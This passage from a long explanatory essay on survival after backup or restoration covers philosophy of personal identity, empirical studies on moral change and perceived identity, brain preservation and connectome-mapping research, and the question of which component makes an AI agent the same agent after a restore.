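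A prosecutor could answer that the real offender is still alive to face punishment in the first story but not in the second. But then Shriya-2's guilt depends on what happened to somebody else, which is what critics dislike about the closest-continuer theory. A reader commenting on eschwitz's post made a better objection. If restored copies are immune from punishment, and Shriya doesn't mind becoming one, she can commit a crime and then restore herself from a backup made before it. The reader concludes that the law has to punish Shriya-2, although several copies could share the punishment.

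This argument works only for people who identify with their restored copies. The threat of punishing the copy should deter Shriya if she thinks of it as herself. If she thinks of it as a stranger, the threat may do little, but she would also see being restored as dying, so it would be no escape. Even where deterrence works, the argument shows only that a society may need to hold Shriya-2 liable, not that she did anything wrong.

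It also matters when Shriya made her plan. If she decided on the crime before the March backup, Shriya-2 remembers deciding and is to blame for at least that. If the idea came to her in June, Shriya-2 is innocent of the plan as well as the act. A court could then confiscate whatever the crime left her with, which would remove much of the incentive without imprisoning her. This would not deter a crime committed for revenge, which may leave nothing to confiscate.

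Backups also affect how people should think about killing and rescue. eschwitz asks whether killing Shriya-2 is murder, and whether it matters if her backup is ten days or ten years old. He also imagines a fire in which rescuers can save either two humans or Shriya and her housemate Alaleh, whose backups are seven months old. He thinks the rescuers should probably save the humans. But if rescuers and hospitals always put irreplaceable people first, people with backups will not have fully equal rights. Someone who secretly deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her even if she never needs it, though eschwitz is unsure whether the wrong is more like assault or reckless endangerment.

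### Chains of memory

Shriya-2's simpler defence, that she cannot remember the crime, goes back to John Locke, who claimed that a person committed a crime only if he now remembers doing so. Thomas Reid answered Locke in 1785 with the story of a brave officer. As a boy, the officer was flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young man, he captured an enemy standard and still remembered the flogging. As an old general, he remembered capturing the standard but had forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the young officer, and the young officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general does not remember anything the boy did, so by the same test he is not the boy.

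Parfit sympathises with the reluctance to punish people for what they cannot remember, but he thinks Locke's claim about identity is plainly false, since he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning. He repairs the theory in two steps. First, he counts lasting beliefs and desires, and intentions that are later carried out, as direct psychological connections alongside memories. Two people are strongly connected if the number of these connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Second, he lets the connections form overlapping chains, so the general is continuous with the boy through all the days between, however little he remembers of his schooldays.

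The repair deals with gradual forgetting, but an old backup causes a different problem. Suppose a technician restores Reid's general from a backup made in the week of the flogging. The restored boy remembers the flogging but not capturing the standard, which happened later. The general and the restored boy are both continuous with the original boy, but no chain leads from the general's last day to the restored boy's first. Their lives branch from the backup, as in a fork, even though the general's ended before the restored boy's began. A strict rule against branching therefore seems to imply that a copy started from an old backup is never the original, even when there is only one copy. Most people would find that too harsh for a backup made an hour earlier but reasonable for one made in childhood.

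### Damage and the spectrum of cases

A damaged backup may lack pieces that no earlier version can supply, and a technician may have to guess at them or take them from another source. Parfit's spectrum arguments, which he developed from an argument by Bernard Williams, concern how much of this loss and replacement a person could survive.

In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon leaves the brain in place but removes memories, adds false ones and alters character, a little more in each successive case, until nothing of the original psychology is left. It is hard to believe that losing a few more memories could make the difference between living and dying, and Williams concluded that the person survives in every case. In the Physical Spectrum, which resembles the replacement of Dave's brain, the surgeon swaps a growing share of someone's cells for exact duplicates, and the last case is in effect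 teletransportation. Similar reasoning suggests that the person survives even when all the original matter has been replaced.

The Combined Spectrum rules out this answer. The surgeon now replaces Parfit's cells with ones modelled on Greta Garbo's at thirty. After a small replacement, Parfit has a few of Garbo's apparent memories and enjoys acting. Near the far end, someone very like Garbo wakes up with a few of Parfit's habits. At the far end, the surgeon has destroyed Parfit's brain and body and built a replica of Garbo from new matter. That person clearly isn't Parfit. So either there is a sharp line where replacing a few more cells determines whether Parfit survives, or there are cases in the middle where "Is this still Parfit?" has no true answer.

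Parfit thinks the sharp line is much harder to believe in, partly because no experiment could find it. The person who woke up might be confident that he was Parfit, but believing it would not make it true. Parfit compares the middle cases to a club that stops meeting for some years, after which a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the original rules did not cover this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club. Parfit calls such questions empty, because anyone who knows what the members did already knows everything there is to know.

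Many people cannot think of their own survival as a matter of degree. Suppose a woman learns that the person who wakes up after a damaged restore will be in agony. She wants to know whether she will feel it, and "partly" doesn't seem to be a possible answer, since whoever wakes up will feel the pain fully. This is the best reason for thinking that the question of whether someone survives must always have a yes-or-no answer. Parfit, who rejects that conclusion, admits that his own view is very hard to believe when applied to oneself.

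He also describes what would count as evidence against him. If a person's psychology depended on something indivisible, such as a soul, surgeons replacing more and more of the brain would find that the old personality survived intact up to some critical point and then vanished completely. Nobody has found anything like this, and what we know about the brain suggests that psychological connections can weaken by any amount. A believer in a yes-or-no answer can still say that there is a line with no outward sign, but such a line wouldn't help anyone decide whether to go ahead with a damaged restore.

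The view that survival comes in degrees has two versions, which people often confuse. On Parfit's version, the degree of psychological connection is definite, but in the middle cases there is no answer to whether the person has survived. The other version treats survival itself as a matter of degree. *Beyond Memory*, an article from a newsletter about biostasis (preserving people in the hope of later revival), holds that a person can survive "more or less fully". On either version, a court deciding who owns a house will need a cut-off, and the facts about the mind don't determine where it should be. eschwitz takes the same view of imperfect backups, reasoning that small errors are surely acceptable because everyone changes a little from day to day, but that a copy with huge errors only resembles the original person, Shriya.

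### Which losses count most

None of this shows which parts of a mind matter most to preserve. Brain disease and injury provide some evidence, because they damage people in different ways. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron rod through his frontal lobe. His character changed so much that his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

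Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people recruited through online support groups for the families and friends of patients. About three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. The patients had one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, causing dishonesty, for example, or a loss of empathy. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement, served as the comparison. The relatives rated how far the patient had changed on 64 traits. For the analysis, Strohminger and Nichols used the 15 traits most closely tied to morality, such as honesty and loyalty, and the 15 least closely tied to it, such as humour and curiosity. The relatives also rated symptoms such as memory loss, and answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed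 to be the same person. The average answers to two of those questions were:

| Disease | Relatives | Still the same person underneath (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | Ever seems like a stranger (1 = never, 4 = all the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 58 | 4.22 | 1.41 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 114 | 3.37 | 2.02 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 2.99 | 2.30 |

The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent, so general severity does not explain the differences. Strohminger and Nichols then built a statistical model to separate the effects of each kind of change. Each coefficient is the difference in perceived identity, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one kind of change while the others stay the same. Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73 and loss of language 0.15. The coefficient for memory loss was −0.03, which is indistinguishable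 from zero.

"Neurodegeneration and Identity" concluded that amnesia has no measurable effect on whether a patient seems to be the same person. This may be too strong, because the main model used 15 moral traits but only one question about memory, and a measure based on one question tends to be noisier, which can hide a real effect. In an analysis of the Alzheimer's patients alone that combined five questions about memory, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but in a group of 114, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. Moral change still had a larger effect, with a coefficient of a little over 0.5.

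The design has other limits. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a hurt or exhausted spouse might have given bad marks for both. Some of the categories are also debatable. Strohminger and Nichols counted apathy as a moral symptom in patients with frontotemporal dementia, and *Putting your money where your self is*, a later paper on identity and closeness, notes that researchers disagree about whether conscientiousness is a moral trait. Every patient also still had the same body and an unbroken history with the family, so people might react differently to a copy started from a file.

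People seem to judge themselves similarly. Molouki (2015) reported in a talk that when people imagined various changes in themselves, moral changes disrupted their sense of continuing identity the most.

People are also less sure that someone is still the same person after a change for the worse than after a change for the better. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) gave each of 140 people one of two stories about Gage, in which his accident was followed by a change either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Participants rated him from 1 (definitely the same person) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when he got worse and 2.61 when he got better. A second experiment used Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants. The average was 3.63 when he later abandoned the plan, and 2.85 in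 a version where he at first opposed giving the land away and later came to support it.

All four averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants still leaned towards "same person" even when the man got worse. Tobia leaves open whether the direction of change biases the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence about identity, or whether identity is itself partly a moral notion. Either way, the effect is a reason not to rely on a family's judgement of a restored copy, because a faulty restore that made a man kinder would probably worry his relatives less than an equally faulty one that made him cruel. In a *Neuroethics* symposium on Tobia's later work, Jennifer Rowe asked whether people would also be more likely to accept the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced the changes. If so, people would be more likely to accept a copy with altered values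 simply because it embraced them.

It is also unclear what participants in such studies mean when they call a patient "a different person". They may mean only that he is very unlike his old self. *The moral self and moral duties*, a later paper on what people think they owe to someone who has changed, argues that similarity cannot explain all the earlier findings and that people's answers partly reflect beliefs about identity. It acknowledges that its design could not fully separate similarity from identity. It also leaves to future research whether people would hold someone less accountable for an old crime if he had since lost his memories or his conscience, a question close to Shriya-2's.

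### Whether a damaged restore is worth having

Some supporters of cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after legal death, argue that their movement should not hold itself to a standard of perfect restoration. According to the Cryonics Society's *Imperfect Restoration*, almost everyone assumes that a revived patient must wake up exactly as she was or not at all, but in ordinary medicine stroke patients often recover only partly, and people come out of comas with altered personalities. Families and courts treat someone with severe amnesia as the same person, and no decent society abandons people with dementia. Since the alternative for a cryonics patient is not existing at all, the Society thinks that even a very imperfect restoration would be a success, provided that the result is "a person worth restoring".

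*Beyond Memory* considers the extreme case of someone who wakes up with no memory of facts or events but could still have her skills, temperament and sense of humour. The article suggests that she may have survived more fully than someone who remembers everything but has a different character, which roughly fits the relatives' answers to Strohminger and Nichols. She could also learn about her past from diaries, letters and videos. According to the article, this probably wouldn't fully replace memory, because knowing that something happened to her is different from experiencing the event as her own. Records can also distort the past.

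Someone could meet the Cryonics Society's standard without being the original patient, because any healthy stranger is a person worth having in the world. The Society also describes the revived patient as a "new instantiation" of an earlier life, which would be true of a good copy whether or not the original had survived. If the person who wakes up is someone else, the original patient still does not exist, so the comparison with not existing loses its force.

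The medical examples show that survival does not require a perfect memory, but they give no reason to think that a person assembled from incomplete remains would be the one who died. A woman with dementia has a living brain that has never stopped working, and other people owe her care because she is there now and can suffer, however much she has changed. The examples are most convincing for a preserved brain that someone repairs and revives with most of its structure intact. The Society goes much further when it suggests that a clone could serve as a "road map" for reconstructing a patient, since a clone has the patient's genes but nothing the patient learned.

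Accepting imperfect results also means deciding when to attempt restoration. The Society argues that almost no ethical doctor who could wake a coma patient in 1970, with some loss of memory, would wait until 2025 for a better result. Waking sooner gives a patient a better chance of finding friends and family alive. But a coma patient ages while waiting, whereas a well-preserved brain may lose little. A premature attempt could also destroy information that a later method would have recovered.

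The Society suggests that patients state in advance how close to perfect a restoration must be before anyone attempts it. Someone who believes that survival comes in degrees could write fairly detailed instructions, perhaps accepting the loss of twenty years of memories but not of her affection for her children. Someone who believes that a person always either survives or doesn't could write the same instructions, but she could not know whether her threshold was high enough to save her.

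## What a backup of a human brain would have to record

A patient can say in advance how much loss she would accept, but her instructions are of little use unless someone can tell what her preserved brain has lost. That depends on how a brain stores long-term memories and character. Most plans for backing up a human being assume that it stores both in static structure, meaning physical features that last even when the brain is inactive. If so, a detailed enough record of a stopped brain would contain what the person knew and much of what she was like.

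### Memories that outlast brain activity

Some of the best evidence for this hypothesis comes from surgery. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop her blood flow while they operate, and her brain's electrical activity stops for a time. According to the review *Structural brain preservation* (2024), this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. According to the same review, avalanche victims whose hearts stopped in the cold can also keep their memories and personalities, even after long periods without blood flow to the brain.

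If long-term memories existed only as ongoing activity, like the contents of a computer's working memory, these people would have woken up without them. Short-term memory probably depends on the momentary state of brain cells, so a person restored from a preserved brain would likely lose her last few thoughts.

Animal experiments support the same conclusion. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes studies in which a drug stopped animals from making new proteins. The drug disrupted the memory when given during or shortly after training but had no effect on recall when given six or more days later, so by then the memory seems to have taken a stable form. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) reports that trained roundworms kept their learned behaviour after researchers cooled them to cryogenic temperatures and revived them. One of the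 paper's authors ran that experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it. A roundworm also has only about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

All this shows that long-term memory can survive a pause in activity, but some supporters of brain preservation need more than that. A cooled patient's brain keeps everything except its activity, including the receptors at each synapse, the channels that make a neuron more or less ready to fire, and the chemical marks on the neuron's DNA. Her recovery doesn't show which of these hold her memories. One finding counts against the most obvious candidate, the dendritic spines, which are tiny bumps on a neuron's branches where many synapses sit. In mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, the spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places when warmed. If the same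 happens in surgical patients, something other than the visible spines must record where the spines belong.

Scientists who doubt that the connectome is enough disagree about what else a backup would need. Some think memories partly depend on molecular details, such as modified proteins inside the cell or the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. On their view, a static record could still work, but it would need much more detail than a wiring diagram. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare what is known about memory with genetics, where biologists know that groups of three DNA letters specify the parts of a protein. Memory researchers agree that synapses are crucial, but nobody knows which feature of a synapse, if any, plays the equivalent role.

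Others think that a static record would leave out something essential about the brain's activity. The surgical evidence counts strongly against the idea that activity stores long-term memories, but activity could still be necessary for reading them. When a patient wakes up after surgery, her brain can use what it has stored, but a technician with a map of that brain would have to work out what each connection does, and might not be able to without recordings of the brain at work.

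### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories) or related topics, and the other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly, rather than of molecular details.

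Far fewer thought anyone could read a memory from such a record. Only 45.6% of respondents agreed that it would be possible in principle to recover one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity, and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Most also thought reading a memory would require measuring at least some individual molecules, although most had agreed that memories are not mainly molecular.

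The survey's best-known result concerns aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians fix the brain with chemicals before storing it in the cold. Assuming the procedure had gone perfectly, respondents gave a median estimate of 41% for the chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. But the answers clustered near 10% and 75%, with relatively few near the median, which suggests that the field is divided.

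Two more questions were about emulation:

| What researchers would have | Median chance that an emulation could reproduce the animal's long-term memory |
|---|---|
| A structural map of the animal's brain, plus recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
| A structural map of the animal's brain, plus recordings from the same animal | 62% |

Respondents gave a full emulation almost the same estimate as decoding a few memories, which is surely easier. One possible reason is that the emulation question supplied recordings from other animals as extra data. The rise from 40% to 62% suggests that many respondents expect structure alone to leave out something about the individual.

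Differences in expertise did not clearly explain the disagreement. The engram researchers' median estimate for decoding was 30%, against 50% for the conference group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and with so few engram researchers the survey could easily have missed a real one. Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded to the invitation. The invitation mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain preservation were overrepresented. One of the three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, so the survey's sponsors have an interest in the subject, though the result is not a clear endorsement of brain preservation.

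### Preserving the brain

To make an emulation from a brain, technicians would have to preserve the tissue, scan it, reconstruct the neurons and their connections from the images, and run the result as a computer model. If one step lost information, they could only guess at it in later steps.

Future Timeline (2026), a popular science site, describes two lines of research on preservation, one on keeping small tissue samples working and the other on keeping the structure of a whole brain intact.

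German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, achieved the most impressive recovery of function so far in adult brain tissue. Ordinary freezing forms ice, which destroys synaptic connections. To avoid this, the researchers took slices of mouse brain about a third of a millimetre thick and replaced much of the water in them with a mixture of antifreeze chemicals. They then cooled the slices so fast that the liquid turned to glass (vitrification). The slices stayed in this state, with their molecules effectively immobile, for between ten minutes and seven days. The researchers then warmed them at about 80°C per second and washed the chemicals out.

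The tissue started working again, with some deficits:

| Measure | Untreated slices | After vitrification |
|---|---|---|
| Resting oxygen consumption (picomoles per minute) | 173.3 | 131.4 |
| Spare capacity to consume more oxygen (same units) | 73.4 | 50.6 |
| Synaptic response after strong stimulation, main hippocampal pathway (baseline = 100) | 157.7 | 138.1 |
| Synaptic response after strong stimulation, pathway into the dentate gyrus (baseline = 100) | 125.0 | 148.0 |

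Resting metabolism fell by about 24%. Slices that received the chemicals but were never cooled to a glass had a very similar figure, 135.1, so the chemicals rather than the cold seem to have caused most of the drop. The last two rows of the table show long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense use, which neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning. On the main pathway it was about a third smaller after vitrification. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but the experiment, with seven or eight slices per group, was too small to rule out a real loss. In the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, potentiation was larger than normal.

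The main cells of one region, CA1, also needed more current to fire, and their synapses adjusted less to rapid bursts of signals. The researchers could observe the tissue only briefly, because any brain slice deteriorates within 10 to 15 hours.

The experiment did not test whether the mice's memories had survived. Long-term potentiation after warming shows only that the synapses could still change, just as writing a new file to a repaired disk shows that the disk works but not that the old files are still there. Dendritic spine density was about the same as in untreated slices, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that the memories survived.

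German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. At first, they added the chemicals gradually through the blood vessels, which drew out so much water that the brains shrank to less than half their normal mass, and the tissue never responded again. Alternating the full-strength mixture with a weaker solution kept the brains at about 70% of their normal mass, but only about one attempt in three produced slices fit for testing. German and colleagues acknowledge that their results, which come from those successful attempts, may show the best case. They also warn against drawing conclusions about cryonics, because their healthy mice had none of the damage that occurs around the time of death.

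### The fourteen-minute pig

Chemical fixation preserves the brain's structure better, but it makes reviving the tissue impossible because aldehydes bind the brain's proteins together within moments. This binding also stops decay, which gives technicians time to add antifreeze slowly, without shrinking the brain. 21st Century Medicine won a prize for using this method to preserve an entire pig brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, which announced the award, described the work as the first demonstration that a large mammal's connectome could be preserved for centuries. The Foundation also said it did not support offering the method to patients.

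The checks for that prize were unusually strict. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), written by the scientist who did the work, describes how Kenneth Hayworth, the Foundation's president, watched the procedure for three days and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. Hayworth then cut and imaged randomly chosen samples himself. He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the three-dimensional images before agreeing to award the prize.

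But the pig was alive and unconscious when the procedure began. No existing law allows that for a human patient, so the scientist's company, Nectome, spent years adapting the method to start after death. Blood vessels in the brain begin to fail within minutes of the heart stopping, and fixative cannot reach tissue whose vessels have failed. In an early 2026 preprint, Nectome reported a procedure for people who choose physician-assisted death, which it had tested on pigs. According to a *New Scientist* article that Clark (2026) reposted as *Huge leap for brain preservation*, the team examined samples from the brain's outermost layer and found clear cell damage when the fluids began to flow about 18 minutes after death. When the delay was just under 14 minutes, the neurons and synapses looked excellent.

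The claim that a brain can be preserved well only within about 14 minutes of losing blood flow comes from *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026), and it rests on very few animals. One pig was well preserved after 13.8 minutes without blood flow, and the procedure failed in two others after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. If there is a sharp limit for pigs, these results show only that it is between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, and a single success cannot show how often the procedure would work at 13.8. Nectome's own working limit of 12 minutes comes from experiments on rats.

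Kalfus and colleagues, who include Nectome staff, also reviewed 60 earlier studies in several species. Fluid reached less of the brain as the delay increased, but the review found no consistent sharp threshold. Some teams got fluid through at least part of a brain after 30 or even 60 minutes, often with the help of cooling or drugs that raise blood pressure. These results do not show that a long delay is safe, because partial flow is a much lower standard than an intact connectome.

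Most independent checking of the new procedure has been on a rat rather than a pig. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched Nectome preserve a rat five minutes after its heart had stopped. Nectome's scientist kept half the brain at −32°C and, to imitate longer storage, put the other half in an oven at 60°C overnight. Critch picked slices at random, sent them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley, and asked several neuroscientists about the images. He concluded that the connections were traceable in both halves. For the pig, Future Timeline credits an image to Hayworth, but an image credit is not a published assessment like the one he gave of the earlier pig.

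Nobody tested whether the 2026 pig brain retained any memory, and fixation made it impossible to test its activity. Samples from the outer layer also cannot show that deeper regions, such as the hippocampus, survived equally well. Nectome still plans to offer the procedure to terminally ill people in Oregon.

Human brains preserved after longer delays have looked much worse. Nectome's scientist began work on one donor, a 46-year-old man with ALS, about 90 minutes after the man died. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) describes another donor, whose brain went into fixative about 20 hours after death.

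| Brain | Delay after death | What the microscope showed |
|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning pig | None; the procedure began before death | Neurons traceable in random samples |
| Pig, 2026 | 13.8 minutes | Excellent preservation in samples from the outer layer |
| Two pigs, 2026 | 18.3 and 22.8 minutes | Preservation failed |
| Man with ALS | About 90 minutes | Swelling and indistinct tissue, which Hayworth judged untraceable |
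| Donor after assisted death | About 20 hours | Synapses still visible, but the tissue full of small cavities |

The last row shows why a technician has to be able to see the synapses and also trace each one back to the two neurons it joins. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a forum post about a January 2026 preprint, reports a similar problem in samples from a cryonics patient's brain, which technicians had vitrified without fixing it first. After four years in storage, the synapses were identifiable, but the tissue had shrunk severely.

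A brain can also look well preserved to the naked eye and on medical scans when its fine structure is distorted. In *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026) found this in the brains of three human donors and a dog. They had used a fixative with added substances that draw water out of tissue. The fixative appeared to have spread well, but electron microscopy showed shrunken cell branches and warped membranes. Anyone storing a brain as a backup would therefore need to examine samples from several regions at high magnification, which could still miss local damage.

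### Scanning and reconstruction

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the existing maps of individual synapses. Technicians stain the fixed tissue with heavy metals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a thousandth of the width of a hair or less), and image every section. A tear or a lost section can break the traced paths of thousands of neurons at the same point. Large pieces of tissue are hard to stain evenly, but *whole brain staining*, from Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard, describes a 12-step method that stains an entire mouse brain without cracking it.

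An electron microscope records shapes and very little chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) notes that the scan mostly misses which receptors a synapse has and which ion channels lie along a neuron, both of which affect how strongly the neuron responds. The information may still be in the tissue, since fixation should keep most proteins in place. Expansion microscopy may help. It swells the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish the synapses, and it can label chosen proteins at the same time. So far, the systems fast enough to image a whole mouse brain this way have worked at a lower resolution.

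Reconstruction means tracing each neuron from section to section. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The work has progressed furthest in small animals:

| Animal | Mapped at the level of synapses by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains, checked by people |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses; people have checked a small fraction of the neurons |
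| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain; people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping and checking a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first roundworm map to around $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons would probably cost more because they are larger and more complicated in shape. Better software has cut the most important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, so the cost per neuron may keep falling. The images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Compression has made such data up to 128 times smaller, which would reduce the total to about 20 million terabytes. Mapping a whole human brain seems physically possible, since fixed tissue can be kept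 for as long as the work takes.

### Running the model

A finished map would show which neurons connect, but a model also needs numbers for how each neuron and synapse behaves. Electrical recordings can supply some of them. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and even in a roundworm the best recordings cover only about half. Many sets of numbers often fit passive recordings equally well, so researchers also need to switch particular neurons on and off and see what changes.

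Research on the roundworm suggests that a connectome alone may not be sufficient. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. Almost forty years later, models based on it could reproduce some simple behaviours in a simulated body, but not everything a living worm does. The median respondent in the neuroscientists' survey expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065, and of a human around 2125.

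Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs one or two terabytes of memory. A leading AI chip in 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so four to seven such chips would have enough memory, although moving signals among them fast enough is a separate problem. Teams with large computing clusters have already run simulations with nearly as many simplified neurons as a human brain has. This shows that hardware can handle simulations of that size, but none of them contained the wiring of a particular person.

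When measurements from an individual are missing, a technician can substitute typical values for each type of neuron. This might be enough to produce a working human brain, but it could erase part of the person. Suppose that some of what a woman has learned depends on how readily particular neurons fire. A model that gives every neuron of the same type the same average readiness would lose that learning, even if its wiring were perfect and its activity looked healthy.

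Zanichelli and colleagues describe an extreme case of filling gaps with plausible material, in which a language model is trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain, and a badly incomplete scan has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

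The model also has to keep changing. Living synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish, and chemicals such as dopamine alter the behaviour of whole brain regions. Most current models leave out much of this. A copy that had every old memory but no working rules for changing its synapses could not learn anything new. Hormones and signals from the body also affect mood, so a model of the brain alone might get a person's moods wrong even if its memories were accurate.

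### What 150 billion errors would do

The Brain Preservation Foundation estimates that a human brain has 150 trillion synapses. A backup that recorded 99.9% of them correctly would still contain 150 billion errors. Whether those errors mattered would depend much more on how they were distributed than on how many there were.

Suppose first that a backup records one synapse in a thousand wrongly and that these errors are scattered at random. Dividing 150 trillion synapses among 86 billion neurons gives an average of about 1,700 each, so a typical neuron would have one or two wrong. Only about one neuron in 67,000 would have ten or more wrong, and even that neuron would have over 99% of its synapses right.

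Averaging would reduce the effect further. A neuron responds roughly to the sum of its inputs. If it has N inputs of equal strength, and the backup records each with an independent random error that is typically a fraction e of that strength, the high and low errors largely cancel, and the sum is typically off by only a fraction e/√N. With 1,700 inputs and errors of 10%, the sum would be off by about 0.24%. Real neurons do more than add, and their inputs differ in strength, but the same principle helps explain how a living brain works reliably with noisy parts.

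A few scattered errors could destroy a particular memory, such as a password, if it depends on a small number of synapses. Nobody knows how much redundancy human memories have.

Errors in a reconstruction also tend to come in groups. If the software mistakenly attaches one neuron's main output fibre to another neuron, every synapse along that fibre has the wrong origin. At 1,700 synapses each, 86 million such mistakes would produce the same total of 150 billion errors. One neuron in a thousand would then have all its output attributed to another neuron. This reconstruction would have the same 99.9% accuracy per synapse as one with the same number of errors spread evenly.

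Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they do not cancel. If the backup makes every input 10% too weak, the sum is 10% too weak however many inputs there are. An error that affects only one type of synapse can be worse. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron and others inhibit it, and the neuron responds to the difference. A neuron with 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition has a net input of 5. If the scan makes all its synapses 5% too weak, the net input falls only to 4.75. If it makes just the inhibitory ones 5% too weak, inhibition drops to 90.25 and the net input nearly doubles, to 9.75. If inhibitory synapses were too weak throughout the brain, the copy might have seizures, or it might have the original's memories but be far more anxious or impulsive.

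A backup could record 99.9% of synapses correctly and still get every synapse of a rare type wrong, if that type makes up 0.1% of the total. Parkinson's disease shows how much a small population of cells can matter, since the loss of dopamine-producing neurons in one small region of the brain can leave a person barely able to move.

Some evidence suggests that preservation affects some types of cells differently from others. After vitrification, German and colleagues found that the main cells of the CA1 region were harder to excite, while those of the dentate gyrus fired normally. In slices from whole vitrified brains, however, the dentate cells fired more than usual under strong stimulation. The balance between excitation and inhibition in those cells did not measurably change, but the comparison included only seven vitrified cells.

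Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a copy is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, but even small errors may matter if they all go in the same direction. An error of 5% might be well within the normal variation of a single synapse, so a technician who checked synapses one at a time would accept it. Only a comparison of whole circuits would show this pattern. For that, the technician would want recordings of the patient's brain from before she died, but recordings of single neurons in people come only from surgical and other clinical settings, and each covers a tiny part of the brain.

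## What counts as the same AI agent after a restore

Copying an AI agent's weights involves none of these scanning errors. But nobody can tell from the weights alone which agent has been restored, because one set of weights serves many unrelated conversations at once. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the large neural network inside an agent as a stateless engine, which turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent runs this engine in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting, and what it gathers is kept outside the weights, in its context, memory and tools. The operator also supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before any conversation.

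An agent that buys supplies for a small company might have the same weights as one that writes bedtime stories. Restoring only the weights would produce a capable model with no record of the company's suppliers.

### Six candidates for what the agent is

*The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI systems understand themselves, lists six things that a person talking to an AI could be talking to. Each would need a different backup and would end in a different way:

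| Candidate | What a backup would have to hold | What would count as its end |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The weights file, and software that can run it | Loss of the last copy, or perhaps retraining that changes the numbers |
| A single conversation | The context up to the latest turn, and access to a model that can continue it | Loss of the transcript |
| A persona, the pattern of behaviour that training and prompts produce | The weights and prompts, or enough examples of the behaviour to train it into another model | No system behaves that way, and nobody can make one that does |
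| The model with its memory, tools and prompts | All of these parts, in states that fit together | Loss of the memory, or of the links between the parts |
| A lineage of related models | Whatever the developer needs to make a recognisable successor | The developer stops making successors |
| All running instances together | The weights, and the state of every conversation at one moment | Every instance stops |

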